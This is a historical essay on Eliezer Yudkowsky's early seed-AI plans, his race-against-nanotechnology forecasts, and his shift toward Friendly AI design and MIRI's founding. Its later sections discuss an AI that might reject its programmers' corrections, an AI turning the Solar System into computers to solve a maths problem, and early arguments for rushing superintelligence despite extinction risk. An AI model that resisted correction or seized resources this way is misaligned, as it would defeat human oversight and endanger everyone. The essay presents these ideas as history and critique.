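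The point about slow neurons is reasonable, but he used it to correct a number that was itself a guess. The correction also made a small private project look feasible at about the time he had started one.

### What "The Plan to Singularity" proposed

A year earlier, in *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) had written that a true mind was "too complex to be developed by any one project" with realistic funding. He thought AI had long disappointed because the field's founders had worked in small groups, on computers far less powerful than a later pocket calculator, and so had favoured theories of thought that promised success with a few simple algorithms. He planned to involve far more people. He worked out the plan's stages backwards from the final machine and set a target date of 2010, or preferably 2005, hoping to finish before anyone developed nanotechnological weapons.

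The central project was Aicore, a general framework for AI programs. Volunteers would develop it as open-source software, which anyone may read, use and change. The obvious model was Linux, an operating system that a Finnish student had started and programmers around the world had improved over the internet. Yudkowsky also had in mind the Web, where small groups had defined the basic protocols and millions of people had then added pages faster than any company could have. He wanted his supporters to write the equivalent of the protocols and everyone else to supply the content.

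The content would come in "domdules", or domain modules, each letting the AI handle one subject. A domdule for cash flow, for instance, might represent accounts and payments, notice that a payment was late, understand what this meant for the company's goals, and invent a way around the problem. Programmers would write the parts that notice simple facts, and the framework would do the general reasoning. In a June 1999 message, Yudkowsky traced the idea to the vision scientist David Marr, who had described the steps by which the brain builds a three-dimensional scene from a flat image.

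The most important domdule was the one for source code. People have a visual cortex but no "codic cortex", so Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter who paints a picture one dot at a time. An AI with a good enough sense of code could improve programs, including itself.

Yudkowsky's best evidence that the plan could work was Eurisko, Lenat's program from the early 1980s, which had revised its own rules of thumb. He called it the best existing example of a seed AI, "or, for that matter, of any AI". It had done well at circuit design and war games, and he wanted the first version of Aicore to equal or surpass it. But a single program nearly twenty years old was weak evidence for so large a plan, and its source code was not available to study. Lenat himself thought that programs like Eurisko stopped making progress without common-sense knowledge, so in 1984 he turned to Cyc,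 a project to enter that knowledge by hand.

Alongside Aicore, the plan called for a programming language named Flare. It would store programs, their data and eventually the state of a running program in XML, a text format that labels what each piece of information is. An AI could then attach notes to any part of a program. In time, Aicore and Flare would together produce a "self-optimizing compiler". Compilers translate human-readable code into machine instructions, and this one would also understand programs well enough to rewrite them to run faster, eventually including its own code. Yudkowsky, who accused himself of "aggravated vaporware", had half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no finished design.

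Yudkowsky planned to fund much of the seed AI research through a commercial software industry. He thought that earlier AI companies had failed by promising to replace human experts, and he proposed a more mundane product, software that would make other software cheaper to write. By his figure, information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States, so even a modest saving would support an industry.

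It would also keep computers getting faster. Each new chip factory cost more than the last, and manufacturers could build them only while people kept buying new machines. But ordinary programs no longer needed the extra speed, so he wanted to encourage "scalable software", which gets better, not just quicker, when it has more computing power. His examples were Eurisko and Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining an enormous number of positions.

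A non-profit institute, starting with one or two full-time developers, would support the volunteers and pay for the final project. Yudkowsky guessed that it needed about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of surviving for three years. At the end, its researchers would turn the best version of Aicore into the seed AI, which he called Elisson. If their own computers were too slow, they would rent a supercomputer for a few days, which would cost a couple of million dollars.

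Yudkowsky expected Elisson to pass quickly through the human level of intelligence. He argued that modern humans (Cro-Magnons) are better programmers than Neanderthals, so a small gain in intelligence around that level must produce a large gain in programming ability. Nobody has tested this claim about Neanderthals. Modern humans had also existed for many thousands of years before anyone wrote a program, so most of the difference between a programmer today and an early modern human comes from mathematics, machines and schooling rather than from the brain.

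The schedule was tight even by his own estimates. He allowed one to two years for a version of Flare usable for AI work, and at least four years before Aicore had a substantial number of users. That left six years for the self-optimizing compiler, several further versions of Aicore, and Elisson. He called the development times "wild guesses" and admitted that his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt was slightly unrealistic.

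### Why a private team replaced the industry

By September 2000 Yudkowsky had given up most of the plan. In a note he added to it, he explained that an AI industry might be unnecessary and that the institute did not then intend to use open-source methods. A private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. He attributed the change largely to a better understanding of the problem, which he had set out in the second version of "Coding a Transhuman AI". He thought this understanding might allow a team to succeed with far fewer resources.

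The institute did not yet have a program that could support this confidence. The plan changed because of an unfinished paper. Yudkowsky (2000) had announced the paper to the mailing list in May, in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived."

Two days later the list was discussing Finney's doubt that a coding cortex could do more than analyse and improve short stretches of a program, as existing tools already did. He argued that anything further would require a deep understanding of what the code was for, which a fragment of a brain could not have. Dan Fabulich, another member, replied that the fragment would do only part of the work and that the rest of the mind would give it its purpose. Fabulich described the design fairly, but his answer relied on the rest of the mind to supply the understanding, and nobody knew how to build that.

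The old plan's great advantage over the new one was that volunteers and paying customers would have found out within a few years whether domdules worked. A private team with a theory could go much longer without such a test. Yudkowsky kept the original strategy as a fallback in case seed AI proved harder than he expected. The institute never built a seed AI, but it did revive one part of the old plan, the Flare project. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute launched Flare in July 2001 under a programmer named Dmitriy Myshkin and cancelled it in 2003.

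### The route that Yudkowsky rejected

Both versions of the programme assumed that people would have to design a mind part by part. In the January plan, Yudkowsky denied that designing one was a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware", or of a few simple principles and a lot of knowledge. In 1998 he described neural networks, which adjust themselves to fit examples, only as components that might supply a seed AI with intuitions or help it form symbols.

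The most capable AI systems of 2026 came from a recipe very close to the one he dismissed. A company trains a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. After each wrong guess, the training program changes the numbers slightly to make the right word more likely. Further training rewards the network for good answers and solved problems. Nobody wrote a domdule for cash flow or a codic cortex. The method is fairly simple, and most of what the systems need besides it is hardware and knowledge.

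More computing power has also improved these systems predictably, a pattern researchers call a "scaling law". World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites an estimate that the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. That is more than twice as fast as the eighteen-month doubling in Yudkowsky's arithmetic, mainly because companies have bought far more chips as well as better ones.

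Yudkowsky was right that a mind is too complicated for a small team to write by hand, but he wrongly concluded that a great many people would have to write it. In current models, the complexity is in billions of numbers that no person chose. The evidence for this approach was weak in 2000, when neural networks were small and most AI researchers did not believe in it either. People still argue about whether today's models have general intelligence, but no hand-designed system comes near their range of abilities.

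Progress in biology has complicated the premise that intelligence comes first and other technologies follow. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that improved itself enormously until it could predict how proteins fold. It would then order custom proteins by email and use them to build molecular factories. AlphaFold, a specialised system with no ability to improve itself, made the breakthrough in protein folding. Nobody has used its predictions to build an assembler, which evidently requires more than knowing how proteins fold.

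### AI research by AI in 2026

Yudkowsky's commercial forecast did much better than his design. He had called source code the natural domain of AI, and programming has become one of the main things companies, including AI companies, pay for AI to do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how staff wrote the code for the first Claude models themselves, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 handed whole files to coding agents, which carry out longer tasks on their own. Claude now writes 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, compared with less than 5 per cent before the preview release of its coding agent, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a report on the company's figures. Code output per person has risen eightfold.

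The median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents cost almost nothing a day in February and about $600 a day by late August, according to a company chart that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog.

These figures show that AI does a large and growing share of the work, but they are much weaker evidence that the work goes faster. Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much progress, particularly if researchers have to wait for computers to run their experiments. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a stricter test for recursive self-improvement. Each system must help build the next, and the next must be better at improving AI, either by needing less work for the same gain or by getting a bigger gain from the same resources. This must continue over successive systems, not happen just once.

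In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to work out how close the industry is to runaway self-improvement. They credit Yudkowsky with popularising, and perhaps inventing, the term "recursive self-improvement". They also argue that Good was wrong to write "unquestionably", because there may be no intelligence explosion if ideas become harder to find or research runs short of something AI cannot supply.

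Their model starts with algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing a developer needs to train a model to a given standard. Between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700. Such improvements affect later ones in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI more capable, so that it can help with the search. The economists express each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1 per cent change in another. Progress accelerates by itself if

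ε₁ + (ε₂ × ε₃) > 1

Here ε₁ is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the rate of new improvements, ε₂ is the effect of AI capabilities on that rate, and ε₃ is the effect of algorithms on capabilities. To exceed the threshold of 1, which works much like Fermi's *k*, algorithms that are 1 per cent better must lead to new improvements more than 1 per cent faster, without extra people or chips. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect is well below 1, which is why they need more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress. AI adds the second term, the indirect effect through AI capabilities.

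Cunningham and colleagues compared the model with real data using an index of AI capabilities from the research group Epoch AI. They calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimated the actual figure at about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. If these rates stay constant, a ten-point rise makes research about 2.4 times as productive, but self-sustaining acceleration would require it to become about four times as productive.

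By this estimate, the intelligence explosion has not begun. The economists call the calculation "back-of-the-envelope", and reports may overstate how much AI helps. The economists also think the 9 per cent has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. A shortage of chips for experiments, good data, or human judgement about which experiments are worth running could still limit it. Yudkowsky's infinite series ignored a similar constraint, the time it takes to make a chip.

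The feedback that exists also differs from that of a seed AI working alone on a rented supercomputer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement can take place across a research organisation of people, AI agents, automated tests and data centres, and does not require one AI to rewrite itself. It remains uncertain whether AI could keep this process going with little human direction. Such an organisation depends on paying customers and a large chip industry, and looks more like the plan Yudkowsky published in January 2000 than the private project that replaced it.

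## Which technology would come first, and why the order mattered

Since Foresight's first conference in 1989, people had argued about whether nanotechnology or AI would come first. Most of them expected both. Yudkowsky, who committed himself entirely to AI, had known about the prospect of nanotechnology since he was eleven. People also disagreed about which technology was more likely to kill everyone. The order mattered because either technology might speed up the other or protect people from it.

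### Automated design without a mind

The design software that Drexler counted on in 1986 was a limited kind of AI. He distinguished "technical AI", which would handle engineering problems, from "social AI", which would deal with people. A program that designs a bearing has to propose a shape, work out how it would behave, compare the result with the specification and try again. It does not have to hold a conversation, so engineers could have automated design long before anyone built a human-like mind.

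In "Nanotech and AI", a 2009 post for the Foresight Institute, Hall judged this forecast so accurate that people now took it for granted. He wrote that nobody could design a complex modern system with pencil and paper. In the 1990s, he had written a program at Rutgers University that designed a microprocessor from a description of the instructions it should execute, and people were already starting to call such work "design automation" instead of AI.

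Hall's example supports only half of the forecast. Automated design made chips far more complex, but it did not bring assemblers, because the main obstacle was building the first assembler. The forecast looks more accurate for protein design, where AI now does much of what Drexler hoped for.

### Yudkowsky's race

In September 1999 a chip designer told the Extropians' list that software was years behind hardware, so it was absurd to expect "nanotech death machines" within days of a breakthrough. Yudkowsky agreed about the software, but replied that the more slowly nanotechnology progressed once it existed, the more it scared him. He argued that a group that went from the first assembler to mature machines in a few days could stop anyone else from getting them. Without good AI and a lot of software written beforehand, the leaders would progress slowly, and the technology would spread until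 it reached someone willing to hold the world hostage.

His messages of 1999 and "The Plan to Singularity" together contain an argument for hurrying:

1. Nanotechnology is the invention most likely to wipe out humanity, mainly through war.
2. Neither defences nor deterrence will contain it, and nobody can count on delaying it until 2020.
3. A being more intelligent than people, with enough power, could prevent the catastrophe.
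4. AI is the best way to create such a being, and effort and money can bring it forward.
5. AI must therefore arrive before military nanotechnology.

The second step rests on a comparison with nuclear weapons. In January 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that a country could develop nanotechnological weapons with less visible warning than nuclear ones, would gain more by using them, and would have a better chance of winning with a first strike. A nuclear power that felt threatened might attack before its rival was ready. He wrote that the only "halfway sane" analysis he had seen was "Nanotechnology and International Security", which the physicist Mark Gubrud had presented at a Foresight conference in 1997.

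Yudkowsky expected nanotechnological war to come before self-improving AI. On 25 March 1999 he told the list that AI would most realistically arrive in 2020 and war before 2015. Even his most optimistic date for his own AI project, 2006, was three years after his earliest date for war. He gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of surviving.

In an appendix to the plan, Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. He started from Drexler's prediction, quoted in *Wired* in 1995, that nanotechnology would arrive in 2015. From this he estimated an even chance that it would arrive by 2012, and a 95 per cent chance that it would arrive between 2002 and 2020. After reports of breakthroughs and large investments, he moved the 2012 date to 2010 or earlier. He put AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040.

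AI therefore had to arrive at least ten years ahead of schedule, which he thought plausible because it was relatively easy to accelerate. Uploading would have had to come thirty years early, which he considered basically impossible. By these figures, even an AI finished in 2010 had no better than an even chance of beating nanotechnology. This helps explain why he set 2010 as the target but preferred 2005.

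Yudkowsky admitted that he knew little about how a nanotechnological disaster would unfold. He could find no account of the stages the technology would go through, or of how long the software for each stage would take to develop. He found it hard to imagine his own reaction to the technology, let alone a government's. Yet his projection of a future without intervention ended with nanotechnological weapons destroying the world. He had reasons to think such weapons would be destabilising, but he got his dates by adjusting the guesses of a few experts, including the technology's leading promoter.

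### If nanotechnology came first

One section of the plan deals with losing the race. Yudkowsky wanted people to design "survival stations" in advance, most likely for use in space, so that builders could launch them soon after the first assembler appeared. A station would have to sustain life indefinitely, hold enough people to grow into a new society, and be out of the line of fire before any army had the weapons. He thought even funding a paper on the subject would be an improvement.

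He had more hope for a "brute-force" seed AI, which programmers would design beforehand but run only when nanotechnology provided vastly faster computers. It would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through more possibilities. His example was Deep Blue. He believed it had examined two billion moves a second to Kasparov's two, so he called it about a billionth as smart as Kasparov. The usual figure for Deep Blue is 200 million positions a second. A larger flaw in the analogy is that chess has exact rules and a clear result, so a program can tell which lines of play are good, whereas an AI searching for improvements to its own mind would need some way to recognise them.

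If that failed, doctors might attach tiny devices to a volunteer's neurons, making the volunteer intelligent enough to write the AI or otherwise rescue humanity. Yudkowsky recognized that building machines to work safely inside a body is much harder than building weapons to work in the open air, so the weapons would probably come first. He also considered that fear of nanotechnology might start a nuclear war. In that case, a store of AI research, perhaps in Australia, might help the survivors do better in the next race.

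### Objections from the Extropians' list

Yudkowsky had predicted that researchers at Foresight or Zyvex, a company trying to build assemblers, would naively release their results and that someone would then reduce the Earth to grey goo. Billy Brown, another member of the list, answered in January 1999 that the people at Foresight took the danger seriously and had thought a good deal about how to avoid it. Yudkowsky replied that "active shields", defensive machines that would patrol for hostile replicators, were "a pipe dream". He conceded that they might cope with malfunctioning assemblers, but said that military assemblers would always defeat the shields.

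Brown was right that Foresight was not naive. Drexler had discussed both the danger and the shields in 1986, and Foresight had given Gubrud a platform. But Yudkowsky's objection concerned the defence against the danger, not whether Foresight took the danger seriously. Neither man could test his view, because nobody had built a replicator or a shield.

Brown also denied that a nuclear war would end civilisation. He thought it would kill an enormous number of people and set industry back a couple of decades, after which people would still reach the Singularity. Yudkowsky answered that the second race might go no better, since the means to build nanotechnology would probably return before the internet did.

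A member who signed himself den Otter thought Yudkowsky had ranked the dangers the wrong way round. He called nanotechnology "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", but thought nobody could predict or resist a superhuman intelligence. He wanted to move to Mars and do almost anything to delay the Singularity until he could become superhuman himself. Yudkowsky answered that "we're all in this together", claiming without evidence that a superhuman being that preserved anyone's self would not kill everyone else. He also argued that turning a person into a superhuman being would take far more advanced nanotechnology than destroying the world would, so anyone who waited for it would have to live through the dangerous period first.

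Anders Sandberg complained that such discussions lacked "calibration", a term he took from Lyle Burkhead for checking ideas against reality. Burkhead had told the forecasters that they were as out of touch with reality as the Scientologists. Sandberg pointed out that technology does not necessarily advance in jumps, and that if one group knows how to do something, others are probably close behind. That makes it less likely that a single laboratory could take over the world, but it does not make an arms race less likely, since closely matched rivals have the most reason to fear each other.

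### Bostrom's comparison of two orders

Bostrom argued for AI first without relying on particular dates. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) ranked ways intelligent life on Earth might suddenly go extinct. Bostrom put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, badly programmed superintelligence fourth and accidental grey goo sixth, though he offered the ranking mainly as a basis for discussion. He had presented an earlier version of the paper to Foresight supporters in Palo Alto in April 2001, and he thanked Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute for comments.

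Bostrom thought that nobody could completely prevent a technology with large commercial potential from being developed, and that a single breach of a ban on self-replicating weapons might be fatal. But he thought people could influence how fast technologies developed, and perhaps in what order. He proposed delaying the dangerous ones and speeding up those that reduce danger, which he called "differential technological development".

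He then argued that it would be better for superintelligence to come first, because it could advise on policy and speed up work on nanotechnology. That would shorten the period between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defences against them. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. Since people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, he thought it better to face them early and get help with nanotechnology.

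As an invented example, suppose that superintelligence carries a 40 per cent risk of extinction whenever it arrives. Suppose also that nanotechnology carries a 30 per cent risk if it comes first, but only 5 per cent if a friendly superintelligence already exists.

| Order | Risk from nanotechnology | Risk from superintelligence | Chance of surviving both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superintelligence first | 5% | 40% | 57% |
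| Nanotechnology first | 30% | 40% | 42% |
| Superintelligence first, but rushed | 5% | 60% | 38% |
| Nanotechnology first, then uploading | 30% | 15% | 60% |

In the first two rows, the risk from superintelligence reduces the chance of survival by the same proportion whichever technology comes first, so the size of that risk does not affect which order is better. Den Otter's objection that superintelligence is the greater danger therefore does not refute the argument, unless people can avoid superintelligence or delay it for a very long time.

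The conclusion changes if the order affects how dangerous superintelligence is. Building it before nanotechnology may leave less time to make it safe. With these numbers, the advantage of having it first disappears once haste raises its risk from 40 to about 56 per cent. This objection applies more strongly to Yudkowsky's version than to Bostrom's, because Yudkowsky wanted to bring AI forward by at least ten years.

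Bostrom acknowledged one possible exception. Nanotechnology would make uploading much easier, and a superintelligence that began as a human mind might be safer than one that programmers wrote. If so, developing nanotechnology first could be better, as in the last row. Yudkowsky had considered the same possibility but saw no good reason to expect superintelligences that began as human minds to be kinder. Nanotechnology could also make matters worse by supplying computers powerful enough for the brute-force AI in his plan.

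Bostrom also differed from Yudkowsky on what to do if an assembler came first. He proposed that states agree on temporary limits and close monitoring until defences were ready, and use force as a last resort against a country that refused. He suggested that these states might owe compensation to that country's people.

### Hall's adult

Hall reached a similar conclusion in his post assessing Drexler's forecast. He guessed that "real" AI was about a decade away and real nanotechnology a decade after that. People who feared powerful technologies often compared giving them to humanity to giving loaded guns to children, and Hall saw some truth in this. Politics had turned nuclear power, which could have supplied clean energy to everyone, into weapons capable of killing everyone. He thought the world could easily end up with "nano-weapons but no nanofactories", but that AI offered the new option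 of giving the children in the comparison an adult.

By 2009, Foresight's president hoped that AI would come first and keep people safe from nanotechnology, which his organisation existed to promote. He had none of Yudkowsky's urgency, since he expected AI to arrive ten years before nanotechnology without any help. He also added the condition "if we build it right", on which the comparison depends.

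### What happened to the forecasts

| Forecast | Made in | Predicted date | Position in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drexler: nanotechnology | 1995 | 2015 | No assembler |
| Yudkowsky: nanotechnological war | 1999 | Before 2015, at the earliest 2003 | Has not happened |
| Yudkowsky: AI that improves itself beyond human level | 1999 | 2020, at the earliest 2006 | Has not happened, though AI does much of the work of AI research |
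| Yudkowsky: nanotechnology | 2000 | Even chance by 2010 or earlier | No assembler |
| Singularity Institute: its own superhuman AI | 2000 | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | Never built |
| Hall: "real" AI | 2009 | About 2019 | Depends on the definition |
| Hall: "real" nanotechnology | 2009 | About 2029 | Not yet due |

AI came first, as Yudkowsky wanted, but nobody had to win a race because nanotechnology did not arrive when he expected. His mistake matters because he accepted the dangers of haste to meet that deadline. In March 1999 he wrote that people could not be choosy about the kind of Singularity they got, and that it was not certain that AI would be less friendly than superhuman people. If he had succeeded by 2005, he would have taken that risk to avoid a war that was not coming.

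Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, used the forecast as evidence that people should not rely too heavily on Yudkowsky's later warnings about AI. According to Garfinkel, the danger from nanotechnology was a substantial part of the case for founding the Singularity Institute. The plan supports this, although Yudkowsky wanted to create a superhuman intelligence in any case, and nanotechnology was his reason for doing it quickly. Garfinkel also quotes him as expecting transformative nanotechnology "no later than 2010", a firmer prediction than the even chance in the plan. Yudkowsky has since disowned what he wrote up to 2001, and asks readers to treat it as the work of a different person with the same name.

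Drexler's record on dates is also poor. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *How and why to read Drexler on AI* cites an evaluation of thirty-year predictions that seven futurists made in 1995, in which Drexler came last. He had expected complete assemblers, uploaded minds, and the revival of people in cryonic suspension by 2026. These predictions were much bolder than the range of dates in his book, which runs to 2036.

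### A satire on expected value

A recent satire on the same forum uses the old forecasts to mock a style of argument common there. Its narrator claims that the world must still hurry to build friendly AI before nanobots destroy it, and values this work by multiplying the chance of success by the number of lives at stake. If there could be 10⁵² future lives, a project with one chance in 10⁴⁰ of saving them would save a trillion lives on average. At $3,000 for each life saved, it would be worth spending $3 quadrillion. The narrator then claims one chance in 10⁴⁸ of building the AI personally and asks for $1 million a year for up to twenty years. By the same arithmetic, that chance is worth 10,000 lives, or $30 million, which is more than the $20 million the request could total.

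The satirist quotes Yudkowsky's estimates of March 1999 accurately, since they match the words den Otter quoted in his reply the same day. But the satirist summarises them less carefully, attributing the whole 70 per cent chance of extinction to nanotechnology when Yudkowsky was estimating humanity's overall chance of survival. The satirist also presents the danger as grey goo, though Yudkowsky thought war "far more likely, and far more deadly", and says that Yudkowsky wanted to rush a friendly AI, when he had just said that he was not being picky. The satirist quotes Bostrom word for word too, but stops just before his exception for uploading.

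The satire also combines two separate mistakes. Anyone who believed there was a 70 per cent chance of extinction would want to act, so Yudkowsky did not need 10⁵² future lives to justify his hurry. His argument failed because the estimates were wrong. The satirist's version fails even if nobody can prove its numbers wrong, because any project can claim a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

Yudkowsky had set out the same method of multiplying probabilities by values in the plan's appendix. In his example, one action has a 30 per cent chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50 per cent chance of leading to the Singularity, while for another action the chances are 20 and 45 per cent. If all other outcomes count as zero, the second action is better whenever the war would be more than half as bad as the Singularity would be good. He said that he never actually did the arithmetic, and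 that the method was the wrong tool when small changes in the assumptions changed the recommendation. It would therefore be the wrong tool for judging the satirist's project, because nobody can tell one chance in 10⁴⁸ from one in 10⁵⁰, yet that change cuts the project's value from $30 million to $300,000.

Some readers of the satire took its target seriously. One found the urgency of 1999 extreme in hindsight but thought the expected-value argument was still powerful. Another argued that people who worry about AI often give informal arguments the confidence that only formal methods deserve. This reader also warned that a community that doesn't keep a proper tally of its predictions will tend to remember the successes. The satirist agreed in earnest, and compared such forecasters to amateur investors who never check their results against the market.

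Garfinkel's list has the opposite bias because he picked out failures, as some of his readers complained. A proper tally would also include Yudkowsky's 1996 hardware forecast, which was off by only three years.

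## Whether a smarter machine would be benevolent

Racing to build AI before nanotechnology made sense only if the AI would be less deadly than nanotechnological weapons. In the 1990s, Yudkowsky gave little thought to how anyone would ensure this. He believed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would find out what was right and do it.

### The belief and its missing step

In *Sites*, a 1996 message to the Extropians' mailing list, Yudkowsky offered an "Interim Meaning of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" It was interim because he did not claim to know the real meaning, which he expected superintelligent minds to discover. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999), he wrote that humanity's role was "to become or create our successors".

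Yudkowsky was less sure that superintelligences would be kind. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) admitted that he had once promised they would be ethical without having "the faintest idea" what "ethical" meant. He wrote that the ultimate good might require breaking humanity up for spare atoms. He reduced people's fate to three questions: whether a superintelligence would need their atoms, whether it would value them, and whether it would force them to become superintelligent too. If it needed the atoms and did not value the people, everyone would die. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, and said that the arguments changed every month.

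The argument for going ahead anyway runs roughly as follows:

1. Either some things really are right, or nothing matters.
2. If some things are right, that is a fact, and a superintelligence would be better than people at finding facts.
3. A superintelligence would therefore do what is right.
4. If nothing matters, creating a superintelligence does no harm.
5. Either way, people should create one as soon as they can.

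The argument has a gap between its second and third steps, because knowing what is right is different from wanting to do it. A con man may understand better than anyone how much his victims will suffer, yet that understanding only helps him deceive them.

Yudkowsky had a reason for thinking that a superintelligence would cross the gap. He expected a self-improving AI to rebuild its own mind many times. He thought that goals with a sound justification would gain support from everything else it knew, while goals that programmers had put there without one would have no such support. If an unjustified goal dropped out even once, the AI would have no reason to restore it. He gave an 85 per cent chance that there was some point at which the justified goals became certain to win. He listed the possibility that human programming might survive in a superintelligence, but called it "totally improbable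 and incredibly dangerous" and warned people not to try it.

His evidence was that intelligent people have long replaced the goals evolution gave them with goals of their own. But a monk who gives up sex and family for God acts from awe, loyalty or hope, which are human motives too, so the example doesn't show that reasoning can produce a motive by itself.

An AI also has to judge each proposed change to its mind by the goals it has at the time. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) illustrates this with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people because he does not want people killed. An AI that cared only about proving theorems would likewise refuse to be changed to care about people, because it would foresee that this would leave it less time for theorems. By 2010, then, Yudkowsky had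 nearly reversed his 1998 view. He now believed that most goals would survive self-improvement, so both good goals and mistaken ones would be permanent.

The fourth step has a different flaw. Yudkowsky wrote in 1998 that he could ignore the possibility that life was meaningless because it cancelled out of his calculations. Suppose that *p* is the chance that something is objectively right, and that creating a superintelligence would then be better than not creating one by an amount *G*. If every outcome is worth zero in the other case, the expected gain is

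*p* × *G* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *pG*

This is positive for any *p* above zero, so the size of *p* makes no difference to what people should do. However, most people would mind being killed whether or not morality is objective. If being killed counts as a loss *L*, and a superintelligence with no morality to discover would kill everyone, the expected gain is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. When *G* and *L* are equal, going ahead is worthwhile only if *p* is more than a half.

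### A fallback in case life was meaningless

In a series of 2008 blog posts about his early mistakes, Yudkowsky traced his change of mind to this second case. He had wondered what an AI should do if life did turn out to be meaningless, and had started designing a fallback. At first he saw this as insurance for a sound plan, but working on the details gradually convinced him that the plan was wrong.

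Yudkowsky's writing from the time fits this recollection fairly well. In "The Plan to Singularity", from January 2000, he wanted a seed AI to improve itself until "it can decide what to do next". He defined failure as any event that sterilised the Earth and destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System. An AI that killed everyone and survived would not strictly have met that definition, though he added that billions of deaths would probably count as at least a partial failure.

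In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), Yudkowsky recalled having been sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical" and that this would look like kindness and love. He still thought the first was probably true but no longer claimed to know the second. The invention of Friendly AI had made things "a bit more complicated". If there was no objective morality, his fallback was to choose endless growth for every human being as the meaning of life. He now gave a value to that case, which his earlier calculation had counted as zero.

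This passage probably dates from 2001, because he revised the *Principles* on 19 April of that year, the day after the institute released the first public draft of "Creating Friendly AI". The *Principles* also keep the older view. He wrote that even if every superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, creating one might be a goal all of humanity could share, since dying to make something better was less pointless than dying of old age.

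### Benevolence as a design problem

Two months later, Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, set out to describe how engineers could build a benevolent, or "Friendly", mind. He ruled out safeguards that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because such safeguards would fail once the AI improved. He also assumed that nobody could hold the AI by force, so the only remaining safeguard was the AI's own goals.

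He did not want to give the machine a list of rules. He imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A perfectly Friendly traffic controller would share their aim and find out the answer. The old belief was therefore partly right, since a more intelligent machine would be better at settling questions of fact, including some that people mistake for moral ones. But somebody would still have to give it the aim of preventing accidents.

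Much of the design deals with the possibility that programmers might give the AI the wrong goal. An AI with what Yudkowsky called "external reference semantics" treats the goal in its program as an approximation of a real goal outside it, as a thermometer reading approximates the temperature. If the programmers object to what the AI is doing, their objection is new evidence about the real goal, so the AI has a reason to accept correction. An AI with "causal validity semantics" also considers how it came to have its goals. If it learns that a programmer made a typing error, it discounts the mistaken line. Both ideas depend on the AI having the right rules for what counts as evidence or as an error. If those rules are wrong, the AI may use them to reject the correction.

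Yudkowsky still hoped for a machine that would find out what was right. In his view, a "truly perfect" Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. If a later researcher wrote a better book on a different philosophy, the AI would redesign itself to match that philosophy.

Yudkowsky also considered a sceptic's example, in which someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and it turns the Solar System into computers to do so. He replied that the story is alarming only because everyone who hears it can tell that the AI is behaving badly. If an AI fully understood how they could tell, its designers might not need to compromise. This holds only if the AI also uses that understanding to choose its actions.

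Drexler, then chairman of the Foresight Institute, praised the work for starting to fill "one of the greatest remaining blank spots in the picture of humanity's future".

### What the institute was founded to do

MIRI's account of its founding says the aim was to accelerate AI, while its early tax returns refer to "Friendly" AI. The dates explain most of the difference. Yudkowsky's plan for the institute, written six months before it opened, was about speeding up AI. American charities that use the calendar year have until 15 May to file their return for the previous year, so the institute's first return was due less than a month after the draft of "Creating Friendly AI", when the word "Friendly" was already in use.

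MIRI's account is probably right about July 2000, and the returns describe the institute well from the spring of 2001. The two purposes also had much in common, since under both the institute would build a superhuman AI itself, and soon. "Creating Friendly AI" marks regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and selective support with a plus sign in the headings of its policy section.

The institute turned to safety around 2001, about four years earlier than some histories say. By the end of 2004 it had published "Creating Friendly AI", along with guidelines for other developers and a second theory of what a Friendly AI should do. In February 2005 it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and that December it began a fundraising campaign in which the investor Peter Thiel matched donations. The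 move brought it closer to Silicon Valley's money, which may be why people remember it as a new beginning.

The institute changed its statement of purpose several times:

| Period | Stated purpose |
| --- | --- |
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| From May 2007 | "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" |
| 2010–2012 | To develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, foster a research community, and improve humanity's chance of surviving new technologies |
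| From 2013 | To ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and to build one "as necessary" |
| 2026 | To help prevent human extinction from artificial superintelligence |

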